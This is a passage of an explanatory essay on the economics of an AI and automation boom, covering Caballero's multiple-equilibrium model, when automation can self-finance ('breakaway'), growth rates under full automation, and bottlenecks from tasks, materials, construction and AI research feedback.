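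- **After AI reaches its limit.** Only conventional capital can still grow, so the dividend falls again. If M is the limit on AI capital, the dividend is A × (K−M)^α × (1+γM)^(−α) × (α+γM) / K.

The carrying-cost schedule gives the yearly income that a unit of capital must bring in for owners to be content to hold it:

carrying cost = q̄ × [δ + ρ / (1 + θ × q̄ × K)]

The break-even price, q̄, is 1.13 in the example. The first term in the brackets covers wear. The second is the long-run interest rate, which depends on owners' impatience, ρ, and on how much they value wealth for its own sake, θ. Workers in the model spend all their wages, while owners save a larger share of their income as they get richer. AI shifts income to owners, so saving rises and the interest rate eventually falls, which makes a large stock of capital cheaper to hold.

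The economy can settle only where the dividend equals the carrying cost. The table applies Caballero's formulas to his example and shows both amounts per 100 units of capital. The last column assumes that investors price capital correctly.

| Total capital | Dividend | Carrying cost | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10.00 | 9.38 | Capital grows |
| 1.15 | 9.11 | 9.11 | Low-capital state |
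| 1.19 (AI starts to spread) | 8.90 | 9.04 | Capital shrinks |
| 1.28 | 8.90 | 8.90 | Threshold |
| 1.44 (AI reaches its limit) | 8.90 | 8.68 | Capital grows |
| 1.53 | 8.56 | 8.56 | High-capital state |
| 1.70 | 8.03 | 8.38 | Capital shrinks |

The schedules cross three times. The low and high crossings are stable states, because an economy that drifts slightly from either returns to it. The middle crossing is a threshold. Capital just below it shrinks to the low state, and capital just above it grows to the high one. If owners didn't save more as they got richer, the carrying cost would not fall and there would normally be only one crossing.

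In the example, wages are about 3.5% higher in the high-capital state than in the low-capital state, because workers have more conventional capital to use. Output is about 11% higher, but workers' share of income falls from 67% to 62% because the earnings of AI labour go to its owners. The long-run interest rate falls from 3.0% to 2.6%.

### Capital against fading optimism

An economy in the low state cannot reach the high state if investors price capital correctly. Investors would gain from the high state once it existed, but at the current level of capital none has a reason to pay more than the break-even price.

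Mistaken optimism can get the economy across. Suppose investors believe that capital will earn an extra x percentage points a year. They bid up its price, and the higher price speeds up investment. In the example, x must be at least 0.29 to open a path to the high state. As results come in and the extra return fails to appear, the belief fades:

x after t years = starting x / (1 + h × t)

The number h measures how fast investors learn. Caballero compares two booms in which investors start out expecting an extra 5 points (x = 5). If h is 0.05, they still expect an extra 3.3 points after ten years, and capital crosses the threshold. If h is 1, they expect less than half a point extra by then, and the boom fails. The optimism has to be large enough to make crossing the threshold possible and last long enough for the capital to be built.

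Once capital has crossed the threshold, its price can fall without stopping growth, because correct pricing is then enough to support further growth. Investors who bought at the peak lose money, but the economy still moves to the high state. If the belief fades before capital reaches the threshold, the price drops sharply and capital wears down to its old level. Interest rates rise during the boom because investment competes for savings, and they fall only later. This makes the period before the threshold especially hard for companies that rely on borrowing.

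In the January version of Caballero's paper, if enough investors expected the high-capital state, their investment would bring it about and justify the prices they had paid. A loss of confidence could also cause a crash without any bad news about AI. In the July version, the high prices are a mistake, and the outcome depends on when investors discover it, though the boom could still leave something lasting.

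Real optimism is less steady than it is in the formula. In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion. By early November, after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% in a day, they were discussing valuations of $1.2–1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Two weeks later the company went public at about $1.5 trillion.

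### What the model assumes

Caballero chose the model's numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data, so the model shows that a boom could work this way, not that the present one will. We cannot use it to determine how close the economy is to a threshold, or whether there is one.

The high-capital state in the example also depends on how fast capital wears out. With the other numbers unchanged, it disappears if depreciation rises from 5% a year to about 5.2%. Raising the limit on AI capital would restore it, but only if depreciation stays below about 7.4%. A chip that lasts five years loses about 20% of its value a year, which suggests that short-lived chips make a lasting high-capital state harder to reach than the example implies. This does not refute the mechanism, because AI makes up only about a ninth of all capital in the high state and changes to other numbers could offset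 the faster wear.

The model also has no debt, so nobody can default, and owners pay for the boom by consuming less. In 2026 much of the money is borrowed, so a fall in prices could bankrupt companies and cut off funds even for sound projects. A real boom might therefore fail even if investors' beliefs faded slowly enough for it to succeed in the model.

Workers look safer in the model than they would be in practice. Their wages never fall below the starting level, even if the boom fails, but only because everyone in the model always has a job. They also have no savings to lose, whereas many real workers own technology shares through their pensions. Because it leaves out workers' savings, the model can't be used to study how far automation depends on them, which is the question behind breakaway.

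### What a crash would leave behind

A crash could start with a year of disappointing sales. Suppose an AI developer has promised to pay $100 billion for computing over the next year, expecting $80 billion from customers and the rest from investors. If sales come in at $60 billion, it needs $40 billion from investors instead of $20 billion, just as they have become less willing to invest. It cuts its orders for later years. Its suppliers then lose sales, their shares in the developer fall in value, and they may have to pay out on guarantees. They cut their spending too, which hurts their own suppliers.

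Some companies would suffer more than others. Microsoft still has cash left after its capital spending, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit at the end of September, before it sold its shares. A developer that uses up $45 billion a year without such a reserve would run out of money much sooner.

If the boom failed, the buildings, power lines and trained models would remain. Whoever bought a bankrupt data centre at a low price could rent out its chips for little more than the cost of electricity and staff. AI would become cheaper to use, and some independent agents that cannot cover their costs today might be able to. The low prices would last only as long as the chips, because owners would have to pay full price to replace them.

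Caballero's paper opens with Keynes's 1931 remark that the investment of 1925–1929 had greatly enriched the world even though some of it was ill-judged. Much of what people built in those years was useful for a long time. An AI crash would leave less behind unless the surviving companies could soon earn enough from customers to replace their chips. That would be difficult if many people also lost their jobs and savings in the crash, because some of those customers would have less to spend.

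## When automation can finance its own expansion

Automation that reduces total wages also reduces the workers' savings that help pay for it, possibly before other savings can replace them. Edhan and Hellman model this problem for a whole economy and ask when the economy reaches breakaway, the point at which automation no longer needs workers' savings.

### Saving without workers

In the model, income comes from physical capital, artificial labour and human work, and people save a fixed share of each type of income. Non-labour saving is what they save from capital and artificial labour income.

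The automation frontier is the share of tasks that artificial labour performs. It runs from 0, when people do everything, to 1. To keep automating, an economy has to replace worn-out machines and AI capacity, maintain the AI tools that help people with the remaining tasks, and push the frontier forward at some pace. The investment requirement is the lowest yearly cost of doing all this. Then:

breakaway surplus = non-labour saving − investment requirement

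The economy has reached breakaway when the surplus is zero or more.

Suppose an economy always produces 100 a year. Capital earns 40, and the other 60 is labour-type income, meaning income from work done by people or AI systems. Automation requires investment of 25 a year. Owners save 40% of what they earn from capital and artificial labour, and workers save 15% of their wages. Before artificial labour earns anything, owners save 16 and workers save 9, which together cover the 25. Once artificial labour earns 22.5, owners save another 9 from it and can fund all the investment themselves. Breakaway therefore comes when artificial labour earns 37.5% of labour-type income.

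The table compares this economy with one in which the owners of artificial labour save only 10% of its earnings. Nothing else differs.

| Artificial labour's share of labour-type income | Workers' saving | Non-labour saving (40% rate) | Non-labour saving (10% rate) | Total saving (10% rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 25.0 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 20.8 | 17.2 | 24.4 |
| 37.5% | 5.6 | 25.0 | 18.3 | 23.9 |
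| 60% | 3.6 | 30.4 | 19.6 | 23.2 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 40.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |

At the 10% rate, non-labour saving never exceeds 22, so breakaway never happens. Total saving also drops below 25 as soon as automation starts, because owners save only 10% of the income that moves to them, whereas workers would have saved 15% of it. The economy would have to automate more slowly or borrow from abroad. At the 40% rate, total saving rises throughout and is always enough to fund automation.

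Whether the same technology reaches breakaway may depend on who owns the artificial labour. A company can use all its profits to buy more chips, while a pension fund pays its dividends to retired people, who spend most of the money rather than investing it.

In the model, building more artificial labour always increases non-labour saving. Whether it reduces workers' savings depends on how easily AI replaces people. If capital earns 40% of income, total wages fall only when the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour exceeds 2.5. Below that, extra AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, and savings from both sources grow.

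### Whether the surplus lasts

An economy can reach breakaway and lose it again if the cost of automation rises faster than the owners' savings. For breakaway to last, Edhan and Hellman require that whenever the surplus is down to zero, the economy's next move does not reduce it further. If the economy keeps its stocks of machines and AI constant and only advances the frontier, the condition is:

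extra non-labour saving from an advance ≥ rise in the investment requirement

In the model's simplest version, each pound spent on advancing the automation frontier automates a fixed fraction of the tasks that people still do. The same advance therefore costs more as fewer tasks remain. If the frontier β is the share of tasks already automated, advancing it costs c / (1 − β) a year, where c is higher for a faster pace.

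The example can reflect this by keeping the 40% saving rate but replacing the fixed requirement of 25 with 23 for upkeep plus 1.25 / (1 − β) for advancing the frontier. Since output is constant, artificial labour's share of labour-type income equals β. The economy still reaches breakaway at 37.5%, where advancing the frontier costs 2 a year. The surplus grows to about 6 at 77%, then shrinks because the last tasks are so expensive to automate, and disappears at about 92%. If the frontier advanced twice as fast, breakaway would begin at 50% and end at 79%.

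Edhan and Hellman also allow that the required pace could instead slow as full automation approaches. They suggest that investors might accept slower progress because automation leaves fewer other investment opportunities. This is plausible, but it means breakaway depends on a pace that the model assumes and does not explain. An economy that falls short of breakaway at one pace could also continue at a slower one. In the example, owners could pay for upkeep alone once artificial labour earned about 29% of labour-type income.

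### Breakaway with lower output or with people still at work

Automation can bring breakaway closer even while it makes the economy poorer. Suppose AI systems take over tasks that they do slightly worse than people, so output falls from 100 to 99, while artificial labour's share of labour-type income rises from 40% to 50%. Capital's income falls from 40 to 39.6, but artificial labour's rises from 24 to 29.7. At a 40% saving rate, owners' savings rise from 25.6 to 27.7. The surplus therefore grows as long as the advance adds less than 2.1 to the investment requirement. Output could fall to about 91 before owners saved less than at the start.

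The model's production function shows when automation lowers output:

M = [(1 − β) × a^θ × L^ρ + β × Λ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

output = K^α × M^(1−α)

Here K is physical capital, L is human labour, Λ is artificial labour, and a measures how much AI helps people with the tasks they still do. M combines the work of people and machines, and α, θ and ρ are constants, with ρ between 0 and 1. Raising β gives more weight to artificial labour and less to people. This lowers output if Λ^ρ is smaller than a^θ × L^ρ, meaning the economy has too little artificial labour to make up for the human work it replaces.

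It is less clear why companies would automate in those conditions, since they would normally avoid a machine that did a worse job for the same money. They might do it if a subsidy made the machine cheap, or if they expected it to improve. The model assumes each advance of the frontier, so it shows only that owners could afford to automate.

Breakaway can also come well before full automation. In the first example, people still earn 62.5% of labour-type income at breakaway. A general strike would stop most production, though the economy could continue to invest without the strikers' savings. Conversely, machines could do nearly all the work while automation still relied on savings from the few remaining wages.

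Investors may start to do without workers' savings before they have to. In a separate part of the paper, Edhan and Hellman let investors choose how much to rely on these savings. They assume that using the savings carries extra costs, such as bank fees, and that replacing them quickly is expensive. Investors who expect total wages to shrink then cut back while workers' savings are still worth having. A chipmaker, for example, might keep more of its profit now because it expects pension funds to have less to invest in ten years.

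### An economy in which owners save nothing

The worry that displaced workers will save less predates the current AI boom. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) presents a model in which people live for two periods. The young do unskilled work, save half their wages, and invest the savings in machines and their own training. The old earn income from skilled work and their machines, and spend all of it. Machines and skills last only one period, so all investment must come from the wages of the young.

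Sachs and Kotlikoff then suppose that each machine unexpectedly becomes ten times as productive. Machines in their model compete with unskilled workers, who are the young, so the wages of the young fall.

| | Before | When machines improve | Two periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| Output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 22.66 |

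The generation that is old when the machines improve gets a windfall and spends it. The young have less to save, so the next generation starts with fewer machines and skills. Investment ends up 60% lower than at the start, even though output is 25% higher. Every later generation is worse off than people were before the improvement.

In Edhan and Hellman's terms, non-labour saving in this economy is always zero, so breakaway is impossible however good the machines become. The result depends on that assumption, which is extreme because real companies reinvest profits and many rich people save. A follow-up paper, *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), found that better robots were more likely to harm later generations when the saving rate was low. In some versions of its model, small improvements did harm in the long run but large ones did good.

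Sachs and Kotlikoff also propose a remedy. When the machines improve, the government takes about a fifth of them from the old. It uses part of what these machines earn to replace them as they wear out, and pays the rest to the young. The young can then save more, which makes up for the savings lost to automation. Machines settle at 2.15 and skills at 1.75, both above their starting levels, and every generation gains.

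### When households and companies make their own choices

Edhan and Hellman do not fit their model to data, so it cannot show how close any real economy is to breakaway. They also assume fixed saving rates, so the model leaves out changes in how much people save. Workers who fear for their jobs might save more, and in Caballero's model of the AI boom, owners save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Either change would help pay for automation, but only the owners' extra saving would bring breakaway closer.

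*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy in which households decide how much to save and companies decide how far to automate. Automation can leave this economy with more capital or less, though the model does not measure breakaway. The capital stock settles at 2.54 without automation, but falls to 2.04 in a pessimistic case and rises to 4.14 in an optimistic one.

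The pessimistic case assumes that automation makes old equipment obsolete, raising the share of capital that wears out each year from 6% to about 19%. It also assumes that automation makes it harder for unskilled workers to become skilled and easier for skilled workers to lose their position. When Bayraktar removed only the effect on skills, keeping the amount of automation the same, the capital stock came to 2.69, slightly more than without automation. Whether capital grows or shrinks can therefore depend on how AI affects people's skills, an effect for which Bayraktar had no causal estimate. Ownership mattered much less. Raising the share of automation profits that went to domestic households from zero to 60% increased the capital stock by about 3%.

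A rough calculation in the same paper puts the United States near the boundary between the two cases, slightly on the pessimistic side. This is weak evidence because Bayraktar had to assume how AI affects wages, and modest changes to those assumptions reverse the result. The calculation also tracks consumption and wages instead of saving, so it provides little evidence about breakaway.

### Savings that do not pay for machines

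Edhan and Hellman count all non-labour saving as money available for automation. But a rich household can also save by buying government bonds or lending to other households, and the borrowers may spend the money on pensions or holidays.

This has happened on a large scale. In *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020) found that saving by the richest 1% of Americans had grown since the early 1980s by 3 to 4% of national income a year, yet investment had not risen. They used tax records to trace the money through the financial system and found that much of it financed middle-class borrowing before 2008 and federal debt afterwards.

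The finding casts doubt on breakaway in the case where it looks easiest, when AI shifts income to wealthy owners who save a lot. In the first example, automation requires 25 in saving, and owners save 30.4 when artificial labour earns 60% of labour-type income. If they lend 8 of this to a government that spends it on pensions, only 22.4 is left for automation, which is not enough.

Past behaviour may be a poor guide if AI offers much higher returns than earlier investments. The largest cloud companies already spend nearly all the cash from their businesses on data centres and similar assets. But companies could cut back if they expected too few customers, no matter how much their shareholders wanted to save.

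### Human owners and breakaway

Breakaway does not require AI to own anything or make any decisions, and an economy run by AI managers could still depend on workers' savings.

There might be few human owners. Bayraktar cites Federal Reserve figures for late 2025, when the richest 1% of Americans held 50.2% of company shares and mutual funds and the poorer half held 1.1%. If people owned artificial labour in the same proportions, automation could stop needing most households' savings while humans still owned all of it.

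A government could also change when breakaway comes. Suppose that, in the first example, it taxes the earnings of artificial labour at 40% and spends the revenue on public services. Owners then have less to save, so breakaway comes when artificial labour earns 62.5% of labour-type income instead of 37.5%. With a tax rate above 62.5%, it never comes. If the government instead invested all the revenue from the 40% tax in automation, breakaway would come at about 23%, and the public would own part of the machines.

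## Machines that build machines and the limits on their growth

An automated sector that can finance its own expansion may still grow slowly. How fast it grows depends on how many new machines the existing ones can make and how much of the work still needs people.

### Why a shortage of workers slows growth

Suppose a country has machines worth 100 and a fixed number of workers. In a year they make new machines worth 50, while old machines worth 10 wear out, so the stock grows by 40%. As with the hammers and hands, each extra machine adds less than the one before. In the table, a tenth of the stock wears out each year, and doubling the machines raises the production of new ones by only 26%, which is what a standard production function gives when capital earns a third of income.

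| Stock of machines | New machines in a year | Machines that wear out | Growth with a fixed number of workers | Growth if machines do all the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 200 | 63 | 20 | 21% | 40% |
| 400 | 79 | 40 | 10% | 40% |
| 800 | 100 | 80 | 2.5% | 40% |
| 1,118 | 112 | 112 | 0% | 40% |

With a fixed number of workers, growth stops at about 1,118, because by then the country needs all its new machines to replace old ones. Rich countries have escaped this limit because better technology lets each worker do more. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts the improvement at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. The stock of machines then grows roughly as fast as output, far slower than 40%.

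In the last column, new machines also add to the workforce, so growth doesn't slow as the stock gets larger.

### The simplest growth rule

If machines do all the work, a stock of machines K produces A × K a year, where A is output per unit of capital. Owners reinvest a share s of this output, which adds s × A × K of new machines. If a share d of the stock wears out, the net increase is s × A × K − d × K. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

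growth rate = s × A − d

In the example, machines worth 100 might produce goods worth 100 a year, half of them new machines. Then s × A is 50%, d is 10%, and the stock grows at 40% a year. If each machine starts work as soon as it is ready, the stock doubles in about 1.7 years (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.4). If all the new machines start work at the end of each year, doubling takes just over two years.

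Growth is sensitive to how much people consume. If owners reinvested only 20% of output, the stock would grow at 10% a year and take about seven years to double. If they reinvested less than 10%, it would shrink.

Full automation would not guarantee fast growth. For the US economy, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, uses a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output, investment of 20% of output, and depreciation of 5% a year. An automated economy with the same figures would grow at only 3% a year. Faster growth would require owners to reinvest much more, or machines to produce more for what they cost. Reinvesting 80% of output, for example, would raise growth to 27% a year.

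Better technology would also speed growth up over time. If A rose by 10% a year in the first example, growth would start at 40% and reach about 90% after seven years. High returns might lead people to save less, but Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about saving, growth would still accelerate as long as A kept rising.

### When machines can reproduce

Trammell and Korinek's main condition is that capital becomes a gross substitute for labour in making capital goods such as robots, factories and power plants. AI and robots would have to do enough of the mining, assembly and construction that a shortage of workers no longer held back production. They would also have to build new machines faster than old ones wore out (s × A > d).

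Other industries could still need people. If every restaurant and school needed human staff, the robots could keep multiplying while the supply of meals and lessons grew much more slowly.

Rising wages can make expensive robots worth building even if robots don't get cheaper. Suppose a robot costs $400,000, does one person's work and lasts as long as other equipment. If equipment earns a third of total income, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that the robot is worth buying once the economy has more than $200,000 of equipment per worker. Below that level, companies earn more by buying tools for people. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines can do all work at some cost, however high, rising wages will eventually make the machines profitable. This could take a very long time.

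When they revised their review in September 2025, the economic data showed no sign of such a change. Capital and labour were still gross complements, growth was not accelerating, and the supply chains for robots and computers showed little evidence of a growth explosion.

A robot with capable hands may still lack the data it needs to do a job well. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model a feedback loop in which companies collect data on tasks during production, the data makes machines better at those tasks, and the machines take over more of them. For example, recordings of technicians repairing pumps could train robots that later replace the technicians.

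With a fixed amount of capital, this loop takes a long time to finish. The share of tasks left to people eventually falls as a power of time, which is much slower than exponential decline. If the share halved whenever the elapsed time doubled, a share of 40% after ten years would fall to 20% after 20, 10% after 40 and 5% after 80. People keep the last tasks because machines are still so inefficient at them that human labour costs less.

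If companies can also accumulate capital, growth in the model becomes explosive, meaning that output reaches infinity within a finite time. No real economy could do that, but the result shows that nothing in the model stops growth from accelerating. Data from one task can also help with related ones. Farboodi and colleagues find that if chains of such connections link every task, machines eventually take over all of them. But where the connections are weak, a few industries with plenty of data may automate quickly while people still do most of the work elsewhere. If mining or construction were slow to automate, that would hold back robot factories.

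### Estimates of the doubling time

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI and robots would remove the main limit on industrial growth, so that output could double every few years or even every few months. They support this with two rough calculations.

New power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, not counting permits, though Tesla's Shanghai factory took ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that could double their number in two years if they built only more factories. If three-quarters of them do this and the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years and doubles in about two and a half years.

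A humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and could work about five times as many hours as a person. If it replaces workers who each cost $50,000 a year, it does $250,000 of work a year. Electricity, maintenance and other costs take $25,000 of that, so the robot pays for itself in under six months. Reinvesting all the earnings in more robots could therefore double their number about twice a year, provided that factories could build them fast enough.

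The robot calculation is less convincing because it uses today's wages. A large supply of robots would push down the price of the work they do. If that price fell to $10,000 for a year of human-equivalent work, the robot would earn $25,000 after costs and take four years to pay for itself. At $5,000, it would never pay for itself. Cheaper robots would help, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that costs could fall by about 97.5% by the time factories made a billion robots a year, if robot costs fell in the same pattern as those of solar panels.

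Fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week. This shows that something with a brain, a digestive system and limbs can reproduce quickly, but it is weak evidence about how fast machines that need computer chips and refined metals could reproduce.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a forum post, bases its estimate on US data on purchases between industries, the same kind of data AI Frontiers uses. It assumes that machines do all the work, that technology otherwise stays the same, and that the economy concentrates on the industries most useful for making more machines. Output could then double in about a year, or in about two years if people consumed a moderate share of it. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also assume full automation and reach a similar figure, according to the forum post.

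An economy can grow faster by concentrating its new capital on making machines. Suppose that 40 of the 100 units of capital in the first example are housing, which makes no machines. The other 60 then make all 50 of the new machines. If all new capital goes into making machines, the machine-making stock grows at 50/60 minus 10%, or about 73% a year, and doubles in less than a year. The economy as a whole grows more slowly at first because it still has the old houses, but they become a smaller share of the total as the rest expands.

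Several estimates of about a year all assume full automation. They suggest how quickly an automated economy might grow, but they are not evidence of when companies could automate the work.

### The last tasks left to people

Automation may also stop short of some tasks, and a few essential ones could hold back everything else. Suppose machines take over 95% of tasks and become X times as productive as today's methods, while the other 5% stay exactly as they are. If output is 1 today, it becomes:

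Y = 1 / (0.95/X + 0.05)

As X grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but the second stays at 0.05, so output can never rise more than twentyfold. The table compares this limit with those for two other shares.

| Productivity of automated tasks | Output, 50% automated | Output, 95% automated | Output, 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
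| 100 times | 2.0 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 20 | 100 |

Once machines are very productive, improving them further adds little to output unless they do nearly all the tasks. Raising their productivity from ten to a hundred times today's level increases output by only 9% when machines do half the tasks, but more than fivefold when they do 99%.

The limit depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is 0.5 in this formula. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which lowers the limit from twentyfold to about 3.6-fold. An elasticity of 0.75 would raise it to 8,000-fold. Nobody can measure this elasticity in an economy where machines do 95% of the work, so the exact limit is uncertain.

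The twentyfold limit also applies only if people who lose their old jobs do not help with the remaining tasks. If people had done all the tasks and now moved to the last 5%, each of those tasks would have 20 times as many workers. If they were equally good at the work, the limit would rise from twentyfold to 400-fold. The actual gain would be smaller, because machines already do many tasks and a displaced accountant may not make a good electrician. Output would still have a limit, but it would be much higher than twentyfold.

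Economists have used similar reasoning to explain why centuries of automation have not produced explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek describe a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which all tasks are essential. If machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at a steady rate, because workers concentrate on ever fewer tasks. Growth becomes explosive only if automation goes much further. Jones (2026) also argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains will not come until machines have taken over the vast majority of bottleneck tasks.

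Jones and Tonetti use the history of automation to estimate how long this might take. They asked ChatGPT to list tasks in several US industries and judge when machines took them over. In the private business sector, machines have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in productivity since then would not have happened.

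They then simulate two futures:

- **Machines improve as they have across private business.** Annual growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration.
- **All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.** Growth begins at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, growth becomes explosive before 2060. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually slows to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

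In the version of the first simulation where the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth does eventually approach 19% a year, but it takes well over a century to get close.

The historical estimates also depend heavily on ChatGPT's figures for automation. When Jones and Tonetti halved those figures, machines' lead over people in private business fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The simulations are therefore better at showing how bottlenecks delay growth than at predicting dates.

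### Materials, energy and building time

Even if machines could do all the work, they would still need materials and energy. Trammell and Korinek think natural resources are unlikely to stop rapid growth soon, because resource owners receive less than 5% of income and their share is not rising noticeably. If that share stays at 5%, doubling the machines raises output by 93% instead of 100%. After ten doublings, there would be about a thousand times as many machines, each producing about 29% less. Growth in the first example would have slowed from 40% to about 25%.

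But the resource share could rise if some material became hard to replace. The 5% figure describes an economy with plenty of copper and electricity at current prices, so it is a poor guide to one that is a thousand times larger. In that economy, the owners of a scarce mineral might receive much more of the income, and extra robots would add little to output until somebody found a substitute.

Energy use could rise far above today's level. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that people could produce 100 times as much energy as now by capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans. That area seems too small. By their figures, that much energy is about 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so solar farms on 2% of the oceans would have to turn about 70% of the light into usable energy. Ordinary panels convert only about a fifth, so they would have to cover about 7% of the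 oceans. This is physically possible but would take an enormous amount of construction.

Copper is a tighter limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that those solar farms would need about 20 billion tonnes, three times the 6.6 billion tonnes in known and estimated deposits. The Earth's crust contains far more, but mostly in concentrations too low to mine profitably today. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better technology to make some of it accessible or provide alternatives. An economy that doubled every year would need the 100-fold increase in less than seven years, which leaves little time to develop new mines.

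Construction time slows growth even when materials are plentiful. The simple growth rule assumes that new machines start work at once. If each one takes T years to build, the growth rate g has to satisfy:

g = s × A × e^(−gT) − d

The extra factor appears because the machines that start work today come from investment made T years ago, when the economy was smaller. In the first example, a one-year delay cuts growth from 40% to 28%. A two-year delay cuts it to 22%, so the stock doubles in 3.1 years instead of 1.7. More productive machines would also help less than the simple rule suggests. Doubling their productivity would raise growth from 40% to 90% without a delay, but only from 22% to 37% with a two-year delay.

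A shortage of one product can therefore hold back the rest. If a chip plant or power station takes three years to build, extra spending on chips and electricity will mostly raise their prices until it opens. Companies can start plants early, but they risk having built too much if demand falls. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that doubling in about a year remains possible after allowing for construction lags and resource depletion. That result applies to an economy already organised around making machines, and one that still had to build the specialised factories would take longer to get started.

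Permits can take longer than construction, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country that waived them could outgrow the others and soon have most of the world's industry. The argument has some force, but no country makes everything a robot factory needs, so a country that waived permits would still have to wait for chips or minerals from countries that kept them.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average and can't grow much faster until new factories open. Most parts are easy enough to obtain, but the main exception is the high-precision reducer, a gearbox used in robot joints. The current supply of reducers would allow about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, roughly 30 times current production. Epoch AI expects suppliers to increase that number. But if humanoid production doubled every year, it would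 reach the current limit in about five years, and making a billion robots a year would take 2,000 times the current supply of reducers.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

AI that is good at research could loosen several of these limits. It might design a robot that needs no precision reducer, or learn to do some of the tasks that still require people. It could also improve AI itself, and the better AI could then do better research.

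This feedback can fade or sustain itself. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further improvement of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements add up to about 20%, and progress returns to its old pace. If each improvement is instead nine-tenths of the one before, they add up to about 100%. If each improvement is larger than the last, the process continues until it runs into some other limit.

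Cunningham and eight co-authors examine the strength of this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Two of them summarise the results in a research note, METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026). They don't claim that the feedback is already strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", but they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The biggest uncertainty is how much the discovery of better algorithms would speed up as AI becomes more capable. Shortages of data, computing power or experiments could cut an acceleration short, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. They call their estimates "very loose" and would like AI companies to publish more data.

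Estimates of how much research effort raises productivity also vary by field. Trammell and Korinek cite a study of the whole economy which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 26%. That is too little for automated research to sustain its own acceleration if production still needs people. For computer chips, the same study implies that doubling research effort eventually brings a 32-fold improvement. Evidence on AI software suggests that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles efficiency. If so, automated AI research could sustain its own acceleration for a while, provided it needed only software and computing power.

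The number of AI systems doing research could also grow much faster than the number of human researchers. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software became as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as the world has human ones. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. But more researchers don't make a drug trial or a metal-fatigue test finish sooner, and they may need data that companies can get only by producing things.

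Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine feedback between fields of research with the extra research that higher output can pay for. In one simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to explosive growth within six years, not counting the time needed to automate software research. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over tasks quickly enough.

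### Whether every task is automated, and when

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about growth to economists' belief in bottlenecks. But Jones and Tonetti's own model produces explosive growth if machines can do every task. So they disagree with people who expect an industrial explosion partly about whether full automation will ever happen and partly about how long it would take.

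Jones and Tonetti give rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport as examples of work that people seem likely to do for at least several decades. Trammell and Korinek argue that people have a finite set of abilities, so machines that matched all of them could do any task, including new ones. This is a good reason to doubt that rewiring will always need a human, but it doesn't settle the case of sport, because spectators may want to watch people even if robots play better.

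A permanent shortage of kindergarten teachers might not slow the growth of machines. It does in Jones and Tonetti's model, where every task contributes to a single product that people either consume or turn into new machines. But a real robot factory with no human staff would not need kindergartens. A permanent bottleneck could stop machines from multiplying only if it were in something they need, such as mining, chipmaking or construction. A permanent shortage of teachers would limit what people could consume, and whether anyone would buy the machines' output is a separate problem.

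The other disagreement is about when automation will happen. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones and Tonetti, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to them. (The March 2026 version of their paper gives just under 10%.) The blogger attributes the difference mainly to expecting automation earlier. The two forecasts could therefore differ widely even if both sides agreed that machines would eventually do everything.

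Slow growth over the next few decades would not show that full automation is impossible. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on private business, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always do 3% of them. The forecast of 30% growth by 2040 is easier to test. It would require the whole economy to grow faster than robot production does now, which is about 26% a year if production doubles every three years.

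## Who would buy the output

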